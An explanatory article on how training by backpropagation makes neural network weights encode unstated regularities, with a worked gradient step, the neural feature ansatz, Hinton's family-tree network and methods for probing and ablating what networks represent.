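# What Neural Network Weights Learn: How Training by Backpropagation Encodes Regularities Nobody Wrote Down

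## What is a neural network told, and what is it left to find?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small calculations of the same kind. The inputs might encode the pixels of a photograph and the outputs the name of an object in it, or the inputs might encode the words of a sentence and the outputs the word that comes next. Developers choose a general design, gather examples, and run a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. They don't write the steps that turn inputs into outputs. A large modern network has billions or trillions of weights. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, traces the word "neural" to a 1940s model of the human neuron and explains that the networks now used for language no longer draw on biology.

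Trained weights encode patterns that nobody programmed. A network trained on enough English text will produce *ck* after short vowels and rarely at the start of a word, though nothing in its code refers to *ck*. To explain how such a pattern gets into the weights, we need to specify which parts of the system people supply.

### Units, layers and weights

The smallest working part is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f. In the notation of *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of lecture slides that goes with the textbook:

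a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Training sets both the bias and the w's, and people usually mean both by "the weights". A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* defines as max(0, x), so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero.

Suppose a unit has to pick out English words spelled with *ei*. The schoolroom rhyme "i before e, except after c" works fairly well for vowels that sound like "ee", as in *believe* and *receive*. The unit has two inputs: x₁ is 1 if the letter before the vowel is c and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the vowel sounds like "ee" and 0 otherwise. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. Of the words *receive*, *believe*, *science* and *friend*, the unit is active only for *receive*, where the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and so the activation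 is 1. The sum is 0 for *believe* (no c) and *science* (no "ee"). For *friend*, which has neither property, the sum is −1, which f turns into 0.

Without a nonlinear f, no choice of weights would produce the right four answers. A plain weighted sum that gives 0 when neither property is present and 0 when either is present alone must also give 0 when both are present.

Units that receive the same inputs form a layer. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each word or picture. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a user's prompt to a chatbot likewise changes the network's activations but not its weights.

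### What people write and what training sets

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a training run: an architecture (the arrangement of layers and the functions the units apply), a dataset, a task in the form of a loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples), and a learning rule, which includes the size of each adjustment and the method for drawing the random starting weights. People write or choose all of these.

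Training produces the weights. At first they are random, and so are the network's answers. Backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The learning rule then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats. If the spelling unit starts at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 and is trained with squared error as the loss, on words that obey the rhyme paired with the right answers, small adjustments will bring the three numbers to 1, 1 and −1 without anyone stating the rhyme. OpenAI, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), described its work on far larger networks in the same way: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

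What a network is told and what it is left to find are not fully separate, because developers shape the weights when they choose the training data. For example, they filter web text before training on it. Jurafsky and Martin note that the classifiers meant to remove toxic pages often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. Filtering out that text changes which dialects the network can learn, even if the developer never considered dialect.

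A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, since a network with enough weights could store the answers one by one. Developers therefore set aside some of the data, called test data, before training starts and do not use it to adjust the weights. The network's score on the test data measures how well it generalises, that is, how often it gives right outputs on inputs it was not trained on.

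### Predicting the next token

A language model is a network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the opening "so long and thanks for", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, compared with −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, if it is "that". The learning rule then adjusts the weights to make the right token somewhat more probable in that context.

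Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Later training on instructions and on people's preferences between answers changes the same weights.

Any pattern in the text that makes the next token easier to predict can lower the loss. "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" is easier to finish if the weights reflect that all three are flowers, and a little arithmetic helps to finish "The square root of 4 is". Jurafsky and Martin add that a model trained on many sentences that begin "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men. These are all regularities, meaning patterns in the data that help to predict the right output, whether or not anyone has stated them or would want them learned.

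### Answers without rules, and rules without effect

A network is "not told" a regularity when nothing in its architecture, loss or learning rule specifies it. This definition doesn't restrict what the data contain.

When a network is trained on labelled images, people supply the answers but not the rule behind them, which they may not be able to state. Each photograph comes with a label, such as "cat", that a person chose as the correct output. The label doesn't show what makes something a cat, or even that the animal matters and the sofa under it does not. The network can reduce its loss by using any pattern of pixels that tends to occur with the label, including patterns the labellers never had in mind.

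Next-token prediction also does without labels. Developers feed the model large amounts of text, and each word serves as the answer to what follows the words before it, an approach called self-supervised learning (Howard and Gugger, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, 2020). Nobody has to decide beforehand which distinctions are worth learning. OpenAI gives an example from Python code, where a piece of quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Nobody gives the model this rule, but it trains on many Python files in which the marks match.

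Some rules are stated explicitly in the training data. Text from the web and from books includes grammar lessons, some of which state that an English verb takes an *-s* after "she". But the loss on that statement is calculated the same way as on any other string of tokens. It falls when the model gets better at predicting the words of the rule, which is different from following the rule.

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on written rules could follow them without seeing examples. They generated 200 artificial grammars, each a short set of production rules governing such things as word order and the place of adjectives. The training data included both rules and example sentences for 100 of the grammars, but only rules for the other 100. The model was then tested on writing valid sentences in the grammars without examples. When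 it trained only on the rules of those grammars, it did about as well as picking words from the vocabulary at random. Training worked when the model first learned from the grammars with both rules and examples, which taught it how a written rule corresponds to behaviour, and then trained on the rules of the others.

The researchers ran the same sequence with small Python functions instead of grammars. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, scored zero on the test functions beforehand and 37% afterwards on functions whose code, but not results, it had seen in training. Seeing a function's code in training helped as much as up to 100 worked examples, though the model was still more reliable when the code was in its prompt. So training on text that states a rule can change a model's behaviour, provided earlier examples have prepared the weights for it.

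In *Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?*, Edman, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on at most 10 million words and tried including six English grammar books. The model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word. Adding the books raised its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical partner, from 74.2 to 75.4. But its average over all the tests fell from 71.3 to 69.3. Edman and colleagues suspect that even the small gain on BLiMP came from the stilted but correct sentences that are common in both grammar books and BLiMP.

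*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) found no evidence that the models it examined could use a grammar book's explanations, even when the book was in the prompt. For Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, most or all of the improvement in translation came from the book's sample sentences and their translations.

People are similar in this respect. In a 1993 Stanford News Service story by Gabrielle Strobel, the psychologist David Rumelhart, who helped popularise backpropagation, said that parents rarely correct a child by introducing a rule. Until adulthood, he said, "we often don't know linguistic rules but follow them anyway."

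### A spelling rule, written and learned

To spell words with *ie* or *ei*, a programmer can write the rhyme "*i* before *e*, except after *c*" as a single conditional statement and add a list of exceptions, such as *seize*, *weird* and *species*. The list can be short. In 1932 Leonard Wheat checked 3,876 words from American school spelling books and found 128 that contained *ie* or *ei*. Only 11 of these were irregular after he allowed for words like *neighbor* and for words with the two vowels in separate syllables. Anyone can read such a program and correct one word without affecting the rest.

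*Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) describes a network trained on a stream of 7 million characters from English Wikipedia, with no dictionary and no rules. Most of the words it generated were real, but about one in twenty was invented. *Sinding*, *fatities* and *complessed* look like properly inflected forms of words that don't exist in English. *Indicatement* has a regular ending, but the English word is *indication*. *Therapie* and *applie* seem to be *therapies* and *applies* with the *-s* removed and the *ie* not changed back to *y*. A store of memorised words would not produce any of these. The network also produced *knwotator* and *ouctromor*, which follow no English pattern, so what it had learned was patchy, unlike a written rule.

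Most language models now have a harder task, because they receive tokens instead of letters. The word *kitchen* may reach the model as one or two entries from a numbered vocabulary, and nothing in those numbers indicates that the word contains a *t*. Training still encodes spelling in the weights. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) recovered the exact spelling of up to a third of the vocabulary from the learned numbers that represent each token at the input of RoBERTa and GPT-2. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) instead asked newer models to spell single tokens after a few examples. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens entirely correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. Each model has its own vocabulary, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

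Spelling rules like the one for *ck* are part of the explanation. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points to *tch* and *dge*, which follow short vowels (*catch*, *badge*), while *ch* and *ge* appear in other positions. When a word is split into several tokens, the earlier tokens limit which letters the later ones can contain, but the first token has no earlier one to limit it. With the common way of splitting words, a classifier trained to detect letters from the model's internal numbers was right 86.2% of the time for tokens inside a word and 75.3% for tokens that begin one. Claude Shannon found the same asymmetry around 1950 when he had people guess a text letter by letter and they needed more corrections at the beginnings of words.

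Itzhak and Levy also gave a model the spellings directly, by building character information into its tokens before training. The model learned to predict text at almost exactly the same rate as one without that information.

### Every number in view

Simon and colleagues stress that experimenters can record every weight, activation and loss value at every step of training, a freedom that few sciences have. They argue that complexity, not opacity, stands in the way of a theory, because the ingredients are all known but interact nonlinearly and in enormous numbers. They are writing about the process of learning, but the same difficulty applies to studying a trained network. Anyone can inspect the weights of open-weight models such as Llama, because the developer publishes them.

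Even the spelling unit has this problem to a small degree, because none of its three numbers, 1, 1 and −1, contains the rule. A weight of 1 has nothing to do with the letter c until the reader knows what x₁ stands for, and the exception for *receive* comes only from the three numbers acting together. Two weights of 2 and a bias of −2, with a weight of ½ to the next layer, would pass on exactly the same values. With three numbers and two named inputs, a reader can work out the rule in a minute. In Llama 3.1 405B, most units take their inputs from other units, which have no names. A person reading one weight per second would need almost 13,000 years to read them all, and would see every number that makes the model write *ck* after a short vowel without coming across the rule.

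## How does backpropagation change the weights?

Backpropagation works out how much the loss would change per small change in each weight. The list of these rates, one per weight, is the gradient. If raising a weight by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.001, that weight's entry in the list is −1. Gradient descent, the simplest learning rule, changes all the weights at once, each in proportion to its entry:

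new weight = old weight − η × gradient entry

The factor η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, a small number that people choose.

Backpropagation finds the gradient for all the weights with one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards. Finding it by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network to measure the change in the loss would take 405 billion runs for a single training example on Llama 3.1 405B. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, points out that the computation needed for the backward pass grows with the size of the network in the same way as for the forward pass.

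### One step, worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, one output unit, and two hidden units, A and B, between them. A hidden unit is one whose correct activation the training data do not specify. A and B are ReLUs, the output unit simply passes on its weighted sum, and there are no biases. A weights the inputs by 0.5 and 0.25, and B weights them by −0.5 and 0.5. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. The training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The forward pass gives:

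- A = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1
- B = −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5
- output = 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- loss = ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125

The output is too low. Backpropagation traces this error back to each weight using the chain rule from calculus. When one quantity affects another through several steps, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each step. Take the weight of 0.25 that connects the input of 2 to A. Raising it by 0.001 raises A's sum by 0.002. The ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged, and A's output weight is 1, so the output also rises by 0.002. The loss changes at a rate of −0.5 (the output minus the target) per unit of output, so it falls by about 0.001. Multiplying the rates gives the gradient entry for this weight, 2 × 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1.

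The calculation for A's other weight is the same except for the input at the start. Backpropagation therefore works out the common part once per unit and reuses it for every weight leading into that unit. This common part is the unit's error signal, written δ (delta): the change in the loss per unit of change in the unit's weighted sum. The backward pass starts at the output and multiplies by the connecting weight and by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one:

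- output: δ = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5
- A: δ = −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5
- B: δ = −0.5 × (−1) × 1 = 0.5

These are the hidden units' error signals. A's is negative because the loss would fall if A were more active, and B's is positive because the loss would fall if B were less active. The two signals are equal in size because the two output weights are. If a hidden unit feeds several units, its error signal is the sum of the contributions from all of them. In a deeper network, the same calculation is repeated layer by layer towards the input.

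With a learning rate of 0.1, the six weights change as follows.

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 1 to A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| Input of 2 to A | 0.25 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Input of 1 to B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| Input of 2 to B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A to output | 1 | −0.5 | 1.05 |
| B to output | −1 | −0.25 | −0.975 |

On the same example, A is now 1.25, B is 0.25 and the output is 1.069. The loss has dropped by a factor of about fifty, to about 0.0024. Most of the improvement came from the four weights into the hidden units. Changing only those would have brought the output to exactly 1, while changing only the two output weights would have brought it to 0.5625.

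The output overshot the target a little because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. A larger step can make the network worse. With a learning rate of 0.3, the output would jump to 2.01 and the loss would be four times its starting value. B's sum would also turn negative, so B would output 0 and its error signal on this example would be 0 at the next step.

The largest safe step depends on how sharply the loss curves. In this example, any learning rate η above about 0.17 increases the loss. Simon and colleagues describe how, in larger networks that train on all their data at every step, the curvature in the sharpest direction climbs to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with more curvature than that, each step would overshoot by more than the one before.

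### Error signal times activity

In every row of the table, the gradient is the error signal at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit (for an input, its value). This holds for any weight. Suppose unit i, with activity aᵢ, feeds unit j through the weight w. A small change in w changes j's weighted sum by aᵢ times as much, and the loss changes by δⱼ per unit of change in that sum. The gradient is therefore δⱼ × aᵢ, and the update is

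change in w = −η × δⱼ × aᵢ

If the sending unit is inactive or the error signal is zero, the weight doesn't change. If A and B had started with identical weights, they would have had identical error signals and stayed identical however long they were trained. Random starting weights prevent this.

In a language model with the usual loss, the error signal at each token's output is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. For example, if the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "so long and thanks for", and the next token is "all", the error signal is −0.56 at "all" and +0.33 at "the". Training then raises the weights from active units to "all" and lowers the weights from the same units to "the".

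The updates to a whole layer form a grid of products, one for each pair of sending and receiving units. Mathematicians call such a grid an outer product. For the four weights into A and B, it combines the error signals (−0.5, 0.5) with the inputs (1, 2). Under plain gradient descent, every step adds another grid of this kind. After T steps, with one example per step, the layer's weight matrix W is

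W = W₀ − η × (δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ)

where W₀ holds the starting weights, xₜ the activities coming into the layer at step t, and δₜ the error signals at its units. The weights accumulate a record of which activities went with which errors. Products that keep recurring add up, and products that point in opposite directions cancel. If a model repeatedly gives *ck* too little probability when units that respond to a short vowel are active, the same weights rise each time.

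Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this formula to work from the 1960s and use it to relate a network's outputs to its training examples. When a new input x reaches the layer, each past example contributes its error signal, scaled by −η and by the dot product of its own input with x (the two inputs multiplied entry by entry and summed). Training examples that resemble the new input therefore count most. In the worked network, the input (2, −1) has a dot product of 0 with the training input (1, 2), so the step leaves its sums at A and B unchanged at 0.75 and −1.5. The input (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the training input, so the step raises its sum at A from 0.75 to 0.9, although the network never trained on that input.

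In a deep network, this similarity is between activations, which change as the earlier layers train. The error signals at each step also depend on what the network has already learned, so the sum is more than a count of what appears in the data.

An ordinary weight matrix stores only the total of the products added to it during training. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand units has a million weights, however many billions of products went into them, and many different training histories would give the same million numbers. Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten when a layer is written as a sum of these products, since every product is still in the sum. Their remark applies to a version of the layer that stores each product separately, so its memory grows with every training example.

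Simpler networks also store knowledge as a sum of products. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes memories with no hidden units, in which storing an association adds to each weight the product of the activities of the input and output units it connects. Each association is spread over many weights that it shares with other associations, so the weights tend to capture what the associations have in common. Recall is perfect if the input vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0 with each other, but otherwise the associations can interfere. If the product uses the error instead of the output activity, the weights stop changing once the answers are right.

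### Mini-batches, Adam and weight decay

Developers usually modify the plain rule by averaging the gradient over a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training examples. This takes much less computation than using the whole dataset and is less erratic than using one example. Many also replace the plain update with Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and sets the size of the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. A weight with tiny but consistent gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reports an experiment that used 0.2%, which would halve a weight in about 350 steps if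 gradient updates did not counteract it.

With mini-batches, the total weight change is still a sum of products, one for each example in each batch. With Adam it is not, because Adam rescales each weight's update separately. Adding weight decay to plain gradient descent makes the starting weights and older products gradually fade. If training continues until the gradient and the decay balance, the weight matrix equals the average of −δxᵀ over the training examples, divided by the strength of the decay. This formula doesn't include the starting weights, although they may have influenced which balance point training reached. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* on this balance.

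### The neural feature ansatz

The sum of products shows how a weight matrix comes about, but it gives little idea of what the matrix will look like. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for this, which *Science* published in 2024. They called it the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer. For the first layer's weight matrix W₁ in a trained network f, it states that

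W₁ᵀW₁ is roughly proportional to the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs x

The left side, called a Gram matrix, has a row and a column for each input. Its diagonal holds the total squared weight on each input, and the other entries show whether the first-layer units tend to weight two inputs alike. On the right, ∇f(x) is the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes with each input. For the worked network before its training step, it is (1, −0.25). The outer product of the gradient with itself is a matrix whose diagonal holds the squares of these rates. In words, the first layer of a trained network puts the most weight on the inputs, and combinations of inputs, that most affect the output.

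The match is often close. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces to detect a smile, a necktie, rosy cheeks or a "5 o'clock shadow", the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. They also compared the two sides at every layer of networks trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, and the median correlation was above 0.85. In those tests they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, which removes some of the randomness that would otherwise lower the correlation.

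The rule can also reveal what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but both sides of the ansatz gave the most weight to the pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

They also tested the rule by building it into kernel machines, an older type of model that predicts from the similarity between examples and normally learns no features. Their version repeatedly measures how sensitive its predictions are to each input and reweights the inputs accordingly, without backpropagation. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues repeated the comparison on 120 tabular datasets, the reweighting raised average accuracy from 83.71% to 85.10%. The reweighting is evidently useful, but this result alone does not show that backpropagation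 produces it in the same way.

The form of the updates partly explains the ansatz. In a network with one output, the error signal at a hidden unit is the output's error times the output's sensitivity to that unit. Each step therefore makes the largest changes to the weights of the units that most affect the output. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, trace the ansatz to this alignment between weight changes and sensitivities, and derive it mathematically for early training under certain assumptions. In one of their trained networks, the two sides of the ansatz had a similarity of 0.93. When they randomised the directions, but not the strengths, of the network's sensitivities to its hidden units, the similarity fell to 0.53.

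*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives a full proof for linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear function. With suitable starting weights and very small steps, the Gram matrix of an L-layer linear network equals the average gradient matrix raised to the power 1/L. For two layers that is a square root, so the two matrices are not simply proportional even in a linear network.

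The rule can fail when units are nonlinear. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a network that computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), using one ReLU for each input. No first-layer unit combines the inputs, so the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are zero. But if the data are evenly spread, both inputs are positive for a quarter of the data, and there the output is sensitive to both. This makes the off-diagonal entries of the gradient matrix positive. No power of the gradient matrix is therefore proportional to the Gram matrix, even though the network computes its target exactly.

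Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, with the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. In all but about one in 100,000 examples, x₁ and x₂ were 1 and x₃ and x₄ were 0. In those common examples the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the average gradient matrix. The rare examples still require the network to compute x₃x₄, which needs much larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times as large. The similarity between the average gradient matrix and the matrix computed from the weights was below 0.07. Their formula, which follows from the balance between gradient and weight decay, reached 0.994, but it applies only at the end of training and matches the weights poorly for most of the run.

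These constructed examples don't explain why the match is so good on ordinary data. Simon and colleagues call the ansatz "heuristic and inexact" but often strikingly accurate, and they consider existing explanations partial. In *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Nyström (2026) studied a weaker condition, that the two matrices share the same main directions whatever their sizes. In the middle layers of the deeper networks tested, two sources of mismatch largely cancelled each other, so a good match did not mean that the sources had disappeared. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on layer and scale and is not "a universal consequence of training".

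### Where the algorithm came from

Seppo Linnainmaa described the backward pass in a 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki as a way to work out how rounding errors in a long calculation affect its result. The thesis was not about neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a related method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, for fitting models in the behavioural sciences, and applied it to neural networks in the early 1980s.

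Researchers already had a good learning rule for networks without hidden units. That rule compares each output with its target, but a hidden unit has no target. In their 1986 chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues presented an efficient way to calculate hidden units' error signals as their main theoretical contribution. In their *Nature* paper that year, they credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently, but their four references included neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos.

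Rumelhart and colleagues mostly added evidence that the method worked. Many researchers had expected gradient descent to get stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart's group found that this rarely caused serious trouble. They encountered the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections gave gradient descent a way around the minima.

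They also showed that hidden units came to represent useful features that nobody had specified, most famously in a network trained on two family trees. In a simpler experiment, a network with six inputs, each 0 or 1, had to detect whether a pattern read the same in both directions. No single input gives any evidence about this, so the network needs hidden units. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, it had found a solution that used two hidden units. In each one, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern added up to zero. The three weights on each side of the centre had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-patterns gave a different sum, which only its own mirror image could cancel. Neither this ratio nor the pairing of opposite signs appeared in the program or the data. The experiment could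 not test generalisation, because the network had trained on every possible pattern.

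## What does it mean for weights to encode a regularity?

Unlike in the symmetry experiment, Hinton kept a few facts back as a test in the family tree experiment of *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He drew up two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, whose trees have the same shape, so Colin's place in the English tree matches Alfonso's in the Italian one. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) link the 24 people in 104 facts, such as "Colin has mother Victoria". Colin's two aunts count as one fact with two right answers. Hinton trained the network on 100 facts and tested it on the other four.

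The network receives a person and a relation and has to output whoever completes the fact. Each person has one input unit and one output unit, and each relation has one input unit. Colin's input is therefore no more similar to his sister's than to an Italian grandmother's. The 24 person inputs feed six hidden units, and the 12 relation inputs feed another six. Two more hidden layers lead to the output.

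After 1,500 passes, the network got all 100 training facts right. Hinton trained and tested it twice, from different random starting weights, and it completed all four held-out facts in one run and three in the other. Associating people directly with answers would have favored wrong answers, because during training the person in each held-out fact had appeared with other answers but never with the right one.

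Hinton then examined the weights into the six person units. One unit responded mainly to nationality, while most of the others responded similarly to an English person and their Italian counterpart. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Rumelhart and colleagues, who described the same experiment in *Nature*, stress that these features are "not at all explicit" in the inputs and outputs. No person unit tracked sex. Hinton attributes this to the relation words, since a word such as "aunt" already fixes the sex of the answer, and one of the relation units only predicted that sex.

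It seems natural to say that this network's weights encode generation. That could mean several things:

- An observer can decode a person's generation from the activations.
- The network uses generation to reach its answers.
- What the network learned about generations covers facts outside its training data.

A network can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, and researchers test each in a different way.

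### Decoding a property from activations

Decoding is easy in the family tree network. Only one person input is on at a time, so the weight from Colin's input and the generation unit's bias determine how active that unit is when the input is Colin. Hinton could draw the weights as rectangles and see the pattern. For larger networks, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts a property such as a word's part of speech. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property.

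A probe is also a trained model, so it may learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could recognise a word from the activations and memorise its usual part of speech, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. For example, it could learn to label *walk* as a verb because it usually is one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one everywhere the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. No language model could have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. They used activations from ELMo, a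 2018 language model, and 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (no hidden units) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

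The control has problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural and rewards pure memorising, because it always gives *love* the same tag, whereas in real English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there pointed the opposite way. Activations help the probe even on random tags, contrary to the control's assumption, because they identify the word whose tag the probe has to look up. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. It reflects both how accurately the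 probe extracts the property and how hard the property is to extract.

Researchers now design controls around the particular shortcuts that could raise a probe's score. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when the experimenters copy it into a run without the reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control. The average margin was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

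A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information, if they encode it in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

### Testing whether the network uses it

Activations can carry information that doesn't affect the output. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nothing in the tree uses it. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene on the network, most commonly by ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of it to see how the output changes.

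Hinton reported no ablations, but his weight decay provides indirect evidence that the network used the generation unit. The decay continually shrank the weights, so a weight could stay large only if the gradient kept restoring it. The large weights into the generation unit must therefore have been reducing the error.

Weight decay can also make an ablation misleading. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so two weights of ½ incur a smaller penalty than one weight of 1. Hinton noticed that training therefore sometimes split one function between two units with nearly identical weights. Zeroing one unit would leave half the signal, perhaps enough for the right answer, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network did not use the property the units encoded.

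*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) illustrates the opposite error with an imagined experiment on BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", BERT correctly prefers *waves* to *wave*. A researcher removes information about which nouns are singular and which are plural from BERT's activations, and BERT no longer prefers either verb. This would not prove that BERT uses grammatical number, because the intervention may also have disrupted information about sentence structure carried by the same activations. BERT might then fail because it can no longer tell which noun goes with the verb.

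Harding therefore sets two conditions for a proper ablation. It must make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain, and it must leave those of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. She includes every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers read the information, and each probe is only a guess. Experimenters can't test every probe and every property, so a real ablation only approximates this standard.

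### Testing on new cases

Four held-out facts are a small test of whether a regularity covers new cases. In the lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky report that the network got about three in four right, and they call this good for a choice among 24 people. Random guessing would be right about once in 24 tries, but knowing the answer's nationality, generation and sex narrows the choice to one to three people. A network that got those three features right and guessed among the remaining people would be correct at least a third of the time.

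The result is thus better evidence for the features than for any particular rule of kinship. One such rule, given in the slides, is that if x has mother y, and y has husband z, then x has father z. Later research found that the network generalised poorly when many more facts were missing from training.

In all four test cases shown in Hinton's paper, the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as we would expect if the two family trees share many weights.

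Hinton wanted to say that the 100 training facts implicitly contained the information needed to complete the other four. He thought this claim would require a general theory of how to generalise from examples, and he knew of none. A held-out test can only show whether the network extends the pattern in the way people consider correct.

### When an activation is wrong

Harding adds the possibility of error to the first two claims. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

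The last criterion separates representation from information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes information as whatever one can learn from an object's causal history, so information is always true, while a representation may be false. For example, tree rings carry information about a tree's age, so if someone counts them and gets the age wrong, the error is the person's.

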